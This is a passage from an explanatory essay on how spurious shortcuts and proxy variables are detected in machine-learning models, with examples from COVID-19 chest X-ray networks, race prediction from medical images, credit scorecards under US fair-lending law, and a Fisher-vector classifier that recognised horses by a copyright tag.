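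They also edited the images. In one experiment they swapped the left-right markers between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. For the patient without COVID-19, the model's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the probability from roughly 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120.

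These are single examples, chosen to test features that the researchers already suspected. The networks could also learn real signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 cases, it clouded the lungs and changed the markers and the edges of the picture. They concluded that genuine signs accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. That conclusion is partly an inference, because some of the accuracy the models kept in Spain might have come from shortcuts, such as the patient's sex or position.

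The gap was just as large when the researchers used a simpler model, a logistic regression fitted to 1,024 features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The features had no names, so a doctor could not identify a wrong weight and correct it, as was possible with the weight on asthma in the 1990s pneumonia model.

A doctor asked to list useful inputs for diagnosing COVID-19 would never have proposed "height of shoulders in the picture", though they would surely have refused it as evidence. A hand-written list would have kept out the shoulders, the markers and the file compression because nobody thought to include them. That protection does not require much deliberation, since a model with 46 inputs can use only those 46. This weakens the premise that people's judgement caught spurious correlations.

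More judgement might still have helped with the data. *From Hume to Wuhan*, an essay on these COVID-19 models, traces many of their flaws to developers' lack of medical knowledge when they formulated the problem. Developers also made little effort to check how the models reached their scores. DeGrave notes that several groups published only one to three saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the score. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing the network's design had little effect, while changing the data had "a very sizable impact".

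Later work partly supports this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a data set for one kind of shortcut. The paper reports that sharpness and contrast alone could help identify COVID-19 in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists. The networks detected no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, but a network trained to detect one shortcut, such as sharpness, cannot rule out others, such as features of the patient's shoulders.

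Data from a single institution can be unreliable too. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, started with a COVID-19 model that had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, which covered a longer part of the pandemic. A shortcut could explain the drop, but so could changes in the disease or in who came to hospital.

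By 2025 some developers were trying to restore a review before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a free program that checks large collections of X-rays and suggests which images a person should look at. According to the paper, adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. Someone still has to recognise when a difference the program finds is a problem.

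### Hand-designed and learned features compared

If hand-designed features gave much protection, COVID-19 models that used them should have been sounder than those that did not. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) allows a comparison because it reviews models of both kinds, built for the same disease in the same months and under the same pressure. The published review covered the 62 papers that remained after the reviewers removed those with poor documentation. Of these, 37 used deep learning, 23 used older methods and two used both.

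None of the 62 papers described a model fit for clinical use. The reviewers found 55 at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and they could not rule out a high risk in the other seven. Reports of testing on outside data were about equally rare among the deep learning papers (eight of 37) and the papers that used older methods (six of 25, with the two mixed papers counted in this group).

Sixteen papers took their images of non-COVID-19 pneumonia from a dataset of children aged one to five, usually without disclosure, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could do very well on such data by telling children from adults. The reviewers list a dozen papers with large demographic differences between the patients and the comparison group, and at least two of those papers used hand-designed features.

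That is what one would expect if the features were formulas for brightness and texture. A child's chest differs from an adult's in size and shape, so the formulas can carry information about age even though age is not on the list. The lists were short enough to discuss. The CT models with hand-designed features used between four and 39 features, so spending five minutes on each would take a little over three hours at most. But discussing the formulas would not have revealed that the comparison patients were toddlers, which somebody had to find out by asking where the images came from.

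Hand-designed features did better on one measure, the risk of bias in the predictors themselves. Roberts and colleagues rated this risk as low in 20 papers because the features had been defined in advance. In 38 papers they could not judge it, because a network had learned features that nobody could describe. In the remaining four the risk was high because whoever assessed the predictors already knew the outcome. These ratings support the claim that end-to-end training made a review harder, but they don't show that anyone used the feature definitions to catch an error.

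The comparison has other limits. About 36% of the older-style papers passed the documentation check, compared with about 15% of the deep learning papers, but the reviewers used different checklists and say the deep learning one was harder to satisfy. They rated the papers and did not test each model for shortcuts. Work done in a hurry during a pandemic may also be worse than usual, whatever the method. Most importantly, the older models mainly used image descriptors, so the review provides little evidence about lists of named clinical variables. It provides no evidence that designing descriptors by hand led to safer models.

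Even an external test could fail through carelessness. One group reported testing its model on a collection that, unknown to them, already contained their training images. The review also cites an experiment in which researchers blacked out the lungs in the images. A network could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

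### Race in the pixels

Kidney specialists could remove race from their equation because it was a single multiplier. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that a network can recover a patient's self-reported race from a scan, which radiologists generally thought was almost impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. These ranges include tests on data from other hospitals.

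The researchers tested whether patient characteristics such as body build and disease could explain how well the networks predicted race from images. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. Diagnoses reached at most 0.61, as did age and breast density combined for the mammograms. A model that used age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, while networks trained on the images exceeded 0.95.

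Named variables can act as proxies for race, but the list in the last comparison carried fairly little information about it, and the X-ray carried far more. A developer who replaces the list with the image therefore gives the model much more information about race without deciding to do so.

Nobody has found a way to remove information about race from X-rays. Cropping would accomplish very little, because in most tests one ninth of an X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. The networks still did well after a filter had removed so much that people could no longer make out any anatomy. Blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but a blurred X-ray is presumably less useful for diagnosis as well. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that saliency maps marked as important, the AUC was still at least 0.67.

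Other studies have predicted race less accurately. An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays reached an AUC of only 0.66, which Gichoya and colleagues suggest may be due to how its network was trained. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Its networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at another institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The experiments suggested that the networks were inferring race from known differences between the groups of patients. Race may therefore be much easier to predict from some kinds of scan than from others.

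The researchers trained their networks to predict race in these experiments, which shows that the information is available, but a network trained to find pneumonia might ignore it. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. Reliance on race could produce that pattern, but so could other faults.

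A reviewer asked to approve "race" as an input to a pneumonia detector would demand a reason. An X-ray has no separate input for race to approve or refuse, and refusing the whole image would mean having no detector. The reviewer can only check the results, by comparing error rates between racial groups. For that, the hospital must record each patient's race, as was also necessary for the care-management program.

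### Whole patient records

The inputs to a model trained on entire medical records are harder to review than a scorecard's but easier than an X-ray network's. The developers of Epic's foundation model can look up what each of its 14,704 tokens means. At five minutes per token, reviewing them all would take about 1,225 hours, or 31 weeks of full-time work, which is expensive but not unreasonable for a product of that size.

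Because the tokens have names, some repairs are possible. If doctors decided that antibiotic orders should not count towards a prediction of sepsis, the developers could delete those tokens and retrain the model. But a record contains many other signs that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood test, a transfer to another ward or a burst of entries in the middle of the night. Caruana's objection to deleting asthma applies more strongly here, because a full record contains far more substitutes for a deleted item than a list of 46 findings does.

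Reading the vocabulary would not reveal all the information the model receives. A doctor would probably approve "potassium test" because it looks harmless. But the fact that someone ordered the test, and the hour they ordered it, may predict the outcome as well as the result does. A model trained on every event in sequence receives all three.

Timestamps allow a test that is much harder with a single scan. Researchers can score a model using only the events recorded before staff first acted on their suspicion, as the University of Michigan did for Epic's older sepsis model. They can do this without guessing which token is the problem, but they need someone who knows the ward well enough to say when the suspicion began.

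## Credit scoring, from variable lists to learned payment histories

American lenders have less freedom in choosing a model's inputs than hospitals, which can train a model on everything in a patient's record without explaining why any of it should count. Since the 1970s, federal law has barred lenders from using certain facts in their decisions and required them to give reasons to the applicants they refuse. Lenders therefore had to look at their inputs, even if they weren't in the habit of doing so, but the law never required them to explain why an input predicts repayment.

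### How a scorecard works

During the 1970s, credit scoring models developed from fairly crude measures of risk into sophisticated statistical systems, according to *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models* (1981). A developer sorts a sample of old accounts into good and bad, then looks for answers on the application form that separate the two. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of the scorecards made by Fair, Isaac, repeats an example that the retailer Montgomery Ward gave to Congress in the mid-1970s. In it, home ownership is a good separator if homeowners hold 90% of the good accounts and only 20% of the bad ones, but sex is useless for telling them apart if men hold 60% of each.

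In the first case, homeowners are 4.5 times as common among good accounts as among bad ones, and everyone else is eight times as common among bad accounts as among good ones. A developer can turn those ratios into points without any opinion about why homeowners repay.

Lenders rarely publish their scorecards, but economists at the Federal Reserve built and published one for research, using American credit records from 2003 and 2004. It has separate versions for people with few accounts, people with serious payment problems and everyone else. This is how the last version scores a hypothetical applicant:

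| Characteristic | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Months since last late payment | never late | 2.70 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | 40% | −0.42 |
| Credit limit on revolving accounts | $10,000 | 0.56 |
| Average age of accounts | 24 months | 0.77 |
| Revolving accounts more than half used | 1 | −0.21 |
| Maximum credit on all open accounts | $20,000 | 0.11 |
| Applications for credit on file | 2 | −0.17 |
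| Longest delay in paying | never late | 0.16 |
| Bank cards with a balance | 2 | −0.04 |
| Starting value | | −1.03 |
| **Total** | | **2.43** |

Anyone can check the total by adding up the points, and a higher total means a lower risk. The chance that this applicant will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within 18 months is 1 / (1 + e^2.43), or about 8%. If the applicant's accounts were 20 years old on average, the line for account age would be worth 1.69 points instead of 0.77, and the risk would fall to 3.4%.

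### What the law makes lenders examine

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from considering an applicant's sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, and income from public assistance. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

Some of the Act's supporters distrusted statistics altogether. Representative Leonor Sullivan wanted lenders to consider the applicant's own creditworthiness, not "statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors". In 1974 the US Commission on Civil Rights advised lenders not to use statistical findings when judging an applicant. A scorecard rates people by how similar borrowers behaved, which is what Sullivan and the Commission objected to.

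Regulation B nevertheless gave scorecards a special status by distinguishing "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" systems from judgmental ones. According to *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards* (Skanderson and Ritter, 2014), a system qualifies for this status only if the lender derives it from data on reasonably recent applicants, develops it for a legitimate business purpose, validates it by accepted statistical methods, and rechecks it from time to time.

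Under Regulation B, a fitted formula that qualifies can use age more freely than a loan officer can. It can give points for age as long as applicants aged 62 or older get at least as many points for it as younger applicants. Under a judgmental system, a lender can consider age only to check that the applicant can legally sign a contract, or to favor the elderly.

None of these conditions requires anyone to explain why an input predicts repayment. The bank whose scanner left a grey line on old loan files might have met the first three by adding a data column that recorded the line. The periodic recheck should eventually have exposed the problem, because new applications never have the line. But a recheck wouldn't catch an irrelevant or unfair input that continues to predict repayment.

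The rule on refusals does more to reveal the inputs. A lender that turns somebody down must give the specific main reasons. With a scorecard, the lender can find them by comparing the applicant's points on each line with the maximum for that line. The applicant in the table loses 0.92 points because the accounts are new, 0.80 because the total credit available is low, 0.43 for a low revolving limit and 0.42 for using 40% of it. The letter would list the first two reasons first. Regulation B's official commentary describes a slightly different method, which compares the applicant with the average for other applicants.

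Applicants can use the letter to see which input to dispute if the record is wrong. The letter can also lead people to object to the use of that input. Poon describes how a reason code designed by Fair, Isaac, apparently about where applicants lived, offended people so much that it prompted a bill in Congress against "redlining" by credit card companies. Fair, Isaac's analysts had accepted location as an input and written the phrase describing it, and the objection came from people outside the company who read that phrase.

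Regulators have also applied the disparate impact test, which examines a practice's results. A 1989 Supreme Court employment case sets out three steps. First, the person complaining must show that a particular practice has a substantially worse effect on a protected group. The lender can then offer a legitimate business reason. The complaint may still succeed if another practice would serve the lender equally well and do less harm. Skanderson and Ritter stress that unequal approval rates alone do not prove a violation, because the comparison must be between people who qualify for the credit.

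In principle, the third step makes lenders compare one list of inputs with another. This is the closest American credit law comes to requiring lenders to check whether a model needs a given variable, but they have to check only inputs that affect a protected group.

### Prediction as a defense

In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978), the marketing scholar Noel Capon acknowledged the advantages of points systems but argued that scoring could be objective and still let lenders discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. Developers tried whatever was on the application form and kept what predicted repayment, an approach Capon later called "brute force empiricism".

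One credit scoring system gave points for the first letter of an applicant's surname, as the law professor Jeff Sovern recalls from a 1982 article. Sovern's *Will Lending Decisions Be Based on Consumer Use of Capital Letters?* compares this with newer lenders' practice of looking at whether people fill in forms entirely in capitals and how long they spend reading the terms and conditions.

A surname's first letter may predict repayment by luck, or because it varies with national origin, which lenders are not allowed to consider. Either way, anyone who asked whether the letter was relevant would see within seconds that it was not. Somebody put it on the scorecard and presumably read its name, so this is a clear case of people using an irrelevant variable even though it was named. We can't tell from this example how common such variables were.

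The industry had already defended itself before Congress, though not in reply to Capon. Montgomery Ward used 26 scorecards, each with about a dozen characteristics. Its assistant credit manager, Richard Cramer, said that no single characteristic could cause a refusal and that each "earns" its weight by separating good accounts from bad. He contrasted this with "blackballing", the older practice of refusing everyone in a suspect group.

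Experienced people often did the blackballing, using their knowledge of lending. A Chicago bank withdrew a form of revolving credit from customers when they turned 63. Lenders' reasons for such rules included the risk of death and the terms of their insurance. MasterCharge turned down a retired couple who owned their apartment outright, had $50,000 in securities and owed $50 to Texaco. They would probably have fared better with a scorecard that weighed their assets and debts than with the people who wrote such rules.

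Poon also reports that in about 1970, an executive at the lender Household Finance had "a feeling" that Black customers repaid less reliably than white customers in otherwise similar circumstances. Earl Isaac, one of Fair, Isaac's founders, proposed testing this. The company built one set of scorecards with race and one without it, and the results were the same, contrary to the executive's feeling.

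Here deliberation would have kept a bad input that a statistical comparison removed. But the comparison was weak evidence about race and repayment in general because, as Poon notes, the data covered only people Household had already lent to. If its staff had accepted only the safest Black applicants, that alone could explain why the two groups repaid equally well.

Fair, Isaac did not object to using race in principle either. Its experimental scoring guide for Household had given points for race. Household said it had dropped the guide in 1970. A Federal Trade Commission official told Congress that some lenders' systems might give a white applicant seven points, an applicant of Spanish origin four and a Black applicant none.

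Bill Fair, the other founder, told a Senate hearing in 1978 that lenders should be allowed to consider race if it helped them tell who would repay. He thought that removing a predictive input would make scorecards misjudge more people. If Congress wanted more loans to go to women or Black applicants, he thought it should set a target for acceptance rates and leave the formula alone. Such a target is easy to check by counting approvals, but the proposal treats past repayment as a neutral standard. Poon counters that a scorecard reproduces the record it comes from, including any discrimination that affected it.

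Congress rejected Fair's view of race, but the Act still helped sell scorecards. In 1976, a banking trade magazine urged lenders who did not yet use points to start quickly. A lender with a scorecard could show that it judged every applicant by the same rule, which was harder for a lender that relied on loan officers. Robert Sanderson, who worked at Fair, Isaac, told Poon that the law brought in lenders who had not accepted scoring before.

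It was still unsettled how the law applied to the formulas. The Federal Reserve Board asked for public comment on how the anti-discrimination rules of Regulation B could apply to credit scoring, and issued its *Staff paper on issues involved in the Boards request for public comment* (1979) with the request.

So the law made lenders stop using a short list of forbidden inputs, which not all of them would have done voluntarily. It also gave them a reason to choose all other inputs by statistical test. Legislators had worried about inputs with no understandable connection to credit, but lenders could meet the standard for a sound system by showing that an input predicted repayment.

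### Refitting a model group by group

Even if a scorecard omits race, another input may stand in for it. Checking this requires knowing each borrower's race, which federal law generally stops lenders from asking about except on mortgage applications. Congress ordered a study in 2003. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) was the first result, and Federal Reserve economists later published a fuller analysis with the scorecard in the table above.

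The study began with the credit records of 301,536 people, taken in June 2003 and again 18 months later. The Social Security Administration supplied race, sex and date of birth for most of them. The main analysis used the 232,467 people who had two commercial credit scores.

The credit bureau TransUnion also supplied 312 named variables that it had created to build its own models, according to the Federal Reserve Board. A program divided each variable into ranges and then used stepwise selection, stopping when no further variable would improve the separation between good and bad borrowers by at least 0.75%. The economists chose that threshold to produce scorecards of about the usual length, and each of the three scorecards had nine or ten variables.

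Nobody judged whether a variable was relevant, and the economists acknowledged that their program left out the "art" of scoring. Still, on a scale from 0 to 100, its average scores for different demographic groups were generally within two points of the commercial averages.

The Board's report then compared how strongly each of the 312 variables was related to repayment and to demographic traits, since a proxy has to be related to both. Few variables were strongly related to race. Some variables about department store accounts were related to sex but only weakly to repayment. Many variables were strongly related to age, especially those that measured how long a person had used credit.

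Next, the Board removed one variable at a time and refitted the model. Most removals changed a group's average score by a point or less, because the remaining variables carried much of the same information. The main exception was the average age of accounts, whose removal raised scores on the main scorecard by 5.4 points for people under 30 and by 6.7 points for recent immigrants.

These comparisons could only identify variables that might be standing in for group membership. The more decisive test was to refit the model using one demographic group, or with an adjustment for group membership. If a variable predicts default only because it stands in for race, its weight should fall to about zero when the model is fitted to white borrowers alone, because race doesn't vary among them. If it predicts equally well within each group, its weight should stay about the same.

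When the economists did this for race and sex, average scores changed by less than 0.2 points. They also reran the program's variable selection under the same conditions, which led to some substitutions, mostly between near-duplicates such as late payments in the past 12 months and late payments in the past 18. The economists concluded that there was little or no evidence of disparate impact by race or sex.

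That conclusion uses a narrower meaning of "disparate impact" than the legal one. It means that the variables did not get their predictive power by standing in for race. Scores still differed between groups, and the average for Black people was 28.3 points below the average for non-Hispanic white people. Late payments can predict default equally well in both groups and still be more common in one because its members have less money to fall back on.

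Age gave a different result. On the main scorecard, the typical account age of people over 61 earned 0.72 more points than that of people under 30. When the economists adjusted for age, the gap grew to about 0.97. The ordinary model had therefore given too little weight to account age, which made older people's scores slightly too low and younger people's slightly too high, the opposite of what most people would expect from a proxy for age.

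The arithmetic of an omitted variable explains how this can happen. Let a be the weight on account age after adjusting for the person's age, c the effect of the person's age itself, and d the amount by which a person's age tends to rise with account age. A model that leaves out the person's age will give account age a weight of roughly

b = a + c × d

Here b was smaller than a, and d is positive, so c must be negative. This means that an older person was a slightly worse risk than a younger person with equally old accounts and an otherwise similar record. That is plausible, since having only two-year-old accounts is normal at 22 but unusual at 60.

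The economists recommended leaving the variable in because the effect was small, lenders did not have the data to adjust for age, and banning the variable would have made the scores noticeably less accurate. They could make a specific recommendation because the problem came from a named variable with its own weight.

Probably no one would have predicted this error from the name, just as nobody foresaw what the pneumonia models would learn about asthma. The problem for immigrants is easier to see. "Average age of accounts on credit report" sounds like a measure of experience with credit, but American credit records usually omit foreign accounts, so someone who has repaid loans abroad for 20 years can look like a beginner. Immigrants repaid better, on average, than other people with the same scores. A loan officer who had moved to the United States might have spotted the problem quickly. The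 economists suggested collecting credit histories from other countries.

The audit is good evidence that named variables help people find and measure a problem afterwards. Because a program had picked the variables, it is weaker evidence about whether scorecard developers would have caught the problem earlier. Commercial scores also used the length of a person's credit history, so developers had not rejected that kind of input.

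### Inputs that regulators attacked

In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission sued CompuCredit, which marketed credit cards to people with poor credit. According to the complaint, the company had not told customers that it might cut their credit limit for using the card at certain places, including bars, pool halls, pawnshops, massage parlors, tire repair shops and marriage counselors. CompuCredit settled later that year.

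The Commission's case was about disclosure and did not establish a ban on lenders penalizing visits to a marriage counselor. Separation can make it harder to pay a debt, so the input may well have predicted default. Many people would still refuse to use it, because it punishes couples for seeking help. People could judge whether a model should rely on this input because the company's list of merchant types named marriage counseling.

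Massachusetts objected to an input more directly in 2025, when its attorney general alleged that the student lender Earnest had used the default rate at applicants' colleges to decide whether to refinance their loans. The state said this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had not properly tested its models for such effects. Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle the case, which also covered other lending practices.

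A college's default rate could pass an ordinary test of accuracy, because it may reflect what graduates earn, which matters to a lender. But it also counts other people's defaults against an applicant who may have a good job and a perfect payment record. This is obvious from the input's name, and the lender used it anyway. As with the surname, a readable input did not ensure that anyone with authority objected in time.

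Named inputs can also help show that an accusation is wrong. In 2019, several customers complained that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women much lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who shared their finances could still have different credit histories, for instance if one was only an authorized user on the other's card. The regulator did criticize how the bank had explained its decisions, as couples had reasonably assumed that sharing money meant having equal scores and nobody had told them otherwise.

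### Models trained on the payments themselves

If payments to a marriage counselor help predict default, a model trained on raw transactions, like those at Nubank and Revolut, can learn to use them without anyone listing counseling as an input. It can also combine them with a new rent payment and a lawyer's bill to form an internal feature that responds to divorce, and the lender may never learn that this feature exists.

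This matters legally because marital status is a forbidden input. A lender can leave it off the application form and still give the model payment records that show a separation in detail. Removing payments to counselors would help only a little, since the rent and the lawyer's bill would remain. The same is true of religion, which regular donations may reveal, and of national origin, which transfers abroad may suggest. Only testing a particular model can show whether it uses such information.

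The lender still has to give reasons when it refuses someone. It can't take the reasons from a list of points, so it has to estimate which parts of the payment history mattered. A common approach is to remove some transactions and see how the score changes.

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 15%. Removing either the cash withdrawals or the gambling payments from the applicant's payment history would lower the estimate to 6%, and removing both would lower it to 5%. Each removal alone lowers the estimate by nine percentage points, but removing both lowers it by only ten, because the model responds mainly to the combination.

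Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the total by averaging each factor's contribution over every order of removal. The withdrawals account for nine points if removed first and one if removed second, so they get the average, five. The gambling payments also get five. The lender could then list both in the letter.

This is a reasonable way to divide the ten points, but another convention could put a different reason first. The calculation also depends on how the model scores an account with its withdrawals deleted, which may look unlike any real customer's account. And the result identifies the transactions but not what the model inferred from them. "Cash withdrawals" might have raised the risk because of their size, their timing, or the neighborhood of the cash machine. A refused applicant or anyone checking for a proxy would want to know which.

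The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had taken over Regulation B, addressed part of this problem in 2022, when it said that a complex model does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender who cuts someone's credit because of their spending would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". Under that reading, CompuCredit would have had to mention the marriage counselor. A lender with a transaction model may be unable to give such a specific reason because it doesn't know which purchases led to the cut.

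One solution is to use software to turn the raw transactions into named variables, such as the number of months in which income covered rent, and to use those variables in the final decision instead of the transactions themselves. A person could review the variables and the lender could give them as reasons, but the lender would lose any accuracy that came from patterns nobody had named. Nubank kept a list of named variables alongside its transaction data, but the transaction part of such a combined model still needs its own explanation.

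No public report appears to document a shortcut in a deployed credit model trained on raw transactions. This absence is only weak evidence that such models are safe. Researchers found the shortcuts in X-ray models because they could download the images, train their own networks and move a shoulder or a metal marker in them to see how the predictions changed. Banks can't publish their customers' payments, and they have commercial reasons to keep their models private.

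Mistakes in credit scoring also take longer to appear, and the record of them is less complete. A hospital can compare a prediction with a diagnosis within days, but a loan may take a year or more to go bad. A lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If a model wrongly turned away everyone who sent money to a particular country, the bank would have no repaid loans from those applicants to reveal the mistake.

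An outside auditor would also need to know who belongs to which group. Skanderson and Ritter describe how regulators estimate race, ethnicity or sex from names and addresses when lenders have no direct record. These estimates can reveal unequal results in a transaction model as well as in a scorecard. The Federal Reserve's next step, tracing the age effect to one variable, would be much harder to repeat in a transaction model. Its economists could do this because the variable had a weight they could compare before and after refitting. When a neural network is refitted, its inner features change too, so there may be no matching weight to compare.

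### Changes to the rules

The legal pressure to look for proxies has become less certain in the United States. Skanderson and Ritter noted in 2014 that lawyers disagreed about whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, although several federal agencies had brought cases on that basis. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that it does not and proposed removing the disparate-impact test from Regulation B. The change would leave in place the list of forbidden inputs and the duty to give reasons. States could also still act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

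Dropping the test of results matters most for the models whose inputs are hardest to inspect. The list of forbidden inputs still does a good deal for a scorecard, because an examiner can read the inputs and see whether race is among them. It does very little for a transaction model. No bank would add a field for race, and without the test, federal law would give the bank no reason to check whether the payment data served as a proxy for race.

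Banks have also had to satisfy the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough influence to get it changed. These conditions are close to those for a safety review, and the review covers the whole model, not only protected traits. A reviewer could ask why a scorecard used the first letter of a surname even if no protected group was worse off. Skanderson and Ritter recommend that lenders combine this review with their checks for discrimination.

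The guidance made the review formal, but it could not ensure that the inputs had meanings a reviewer could question. A reviewer who sees the variable "average age of accounts" can ask whether it penalizes immigrants, whose accounts are often newer. When the input is ten years of card payments, the reviewer has to decide which patterns to look for, and will mostly find those someone already suspected.

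The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Providers have to examine their data for possible biases, document how the system works and arrange for human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act also lets providers process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, with strict safeguards when they need it to detect and correct bias. American lenders generally may not ask for that information on a credit card application.

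## Image recognition before and after learned features

Image recognition researchers didn't lose a human-readable list of inputs when they adopted learned features, as a lender does when it moves from a scorecard to raw transactions, because the image descriptors they had used before didn't correspond to anything with a name.

Image recognition offers a test of a related idea, that classifiers rely on more sensible cues when people design their features. In the best-documented comparison, the classifier with hand-designed features recognised horses partly by a copyright tag, and the neural network did not.

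### How a Fisher vector classifier works

Fisher vectors, the method behind the runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet contest, were among the most accurate ways to represent a photograph before deep learning. A typical Fisher vector classifier first shrinks the photograph and converts it to greyscale. It then computes a SIFT descriptor for each of tens of thousands of small, overlapping patches. A standard statistical procedure compresses each descriptor from 128 numbers to 80.

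The next stage uses a visual vocabulary, which the program learns from the training photographs without using their labels. The program sorts the descriptors from many photographs into 256 overlapping clusters, which nobody names. Each cluster has a centre, a spread, and a weight that reflects how common such patches are. One cluster might collect patches with a sharp horizontal edge, which could come from a horizon, a shelf or a line of print.

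The program then measures how the patches in a new photograph differ from each cluster's centre. For one cluster and one of the 80 numbers, it calculates:

F = average over all patches of γ(x − μ) / (σ√π)

Here x is the patch's value, μ is the cluster's centre, σ is its spread, π is its weight, and γ is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the patch belongs to the cluster. A patch that belongs half to a cluster with weight 0.04, and whose value is one spread above the centre, contributes 0.5 × 1 / √0.04 = 2.5 to the average. A similar formula measures whether the patches vary more than the cluster usually does, and one more number measures how much of the picture belongs to the cluster. That makes 1 + 80 + 80 = 161 numbers per cluster, or 41,216 for all 256 clusters.

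An average over the whole photograph loses information about position, so the program repeats the calculation for three strips and four quarters of the picture. Together with the whole photograph, these make eight regions and about 330,000 numbers. After some rescaling, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers, with separate weights for each kind of object.

Anyone can look up those weights, as with a credit scorecard. But a typical weight applies to a quantity such as the average distance, on the twelfth of 80 compressed measurements, between patches in the bottom-left quarter of the image and the centre of cluster 97. A reviewer would have nothing to discuss about that quantity, as with the value of a single pixel.

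### Horses with a copyright tag

In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They scored both by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't. If the only two horse photographs ranked first and fourth, precision would be 1/1 at the first horse photograph and 2/4 at the second, averaging 75%.

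The network's mean score over the 20 kinds of object was 72.12%. The paper gives the Fisher vector classifier's mean as 55.99%, but this is probably a misprint, because its 20 separate scores average 59.99%. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45%, nearly equal to the network's 81.60%.

To find out what each score depended on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a classifier's score among the pixels and displays the result as a heatmap. It works backwards from the score, one layer at a time:

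Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i in the layer below contributed to it. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get relevances of 4 and 2. At the end, each pixel has a share, and the shares add up to roughly the original score. Lapuschkin and colleagues extended the method to Fisher vectors by passing relevance from the 330,000 numbers back to the patches and spreading each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels.

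They also checked that the heatmaps showed which parts of an image the classifier relied on. The classifier's score fell faster when they replaced the patches the heatmaps ranked most relevant first than when they replaced patches in random order.

In a photograph of a horse, the network's heatmap was brightest on the horse. The Fisher vector heatmap was brightest in the bottom-left corner, which had a small copyright tag. The average heatmap for many horse photographs had the same bright corner.

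A follow-up paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), found the tag in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting the tag out greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for a horse but barely changed the network's answer. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

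The edited pictures are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, because only the tag had changed. Still, a tag on a fifth of the photographs cannot by itself explain a score of 80%. The 2019 paper used a program to group similar heatmaps and found four main patterns. Two were the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. The third was a horse with its rider, and the fourth was the wooden hurdles and other surroundings of riding events.

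Anyone asked whether a copyright tag should count as evidence for a horse would say no, but the designers of Fisher vectors never faced that question because nothing in the descriptors or the clusters refers to tags. They divided the picture into regions to improve accuracy, which gave the bottom-left quarter, where the tag usually was, its own set of numbers. This probably made it easier for the classifier to learn to recognize horses by the tag.

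Researchers used the benchmark for years, and apparently nobody noticed the tag, though people could have caught it by looking at the photographs. Viewing all 9,963 for five seconds each would take about 14 hours.

### Boats and water

The Fisher vector classifier scored 70.88% on boats and the network scored 77.20%. That gap was small compared with birds or sheep, where the network led by about 25 points or more. The Fisher vector heatmaps for boats were brightest on the water below the boat. When the researchers tried a picture of a shipwreck on land, the classifier labeled it "aeroplane".

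People had drawn a box around every object in the benchmark, so the 2016 paper could measure how much each classifier relied on the surroundings. It defined a context ratio:

μ = (average relevance of pixels outside the box) / (average relevance of pixels inside the box)

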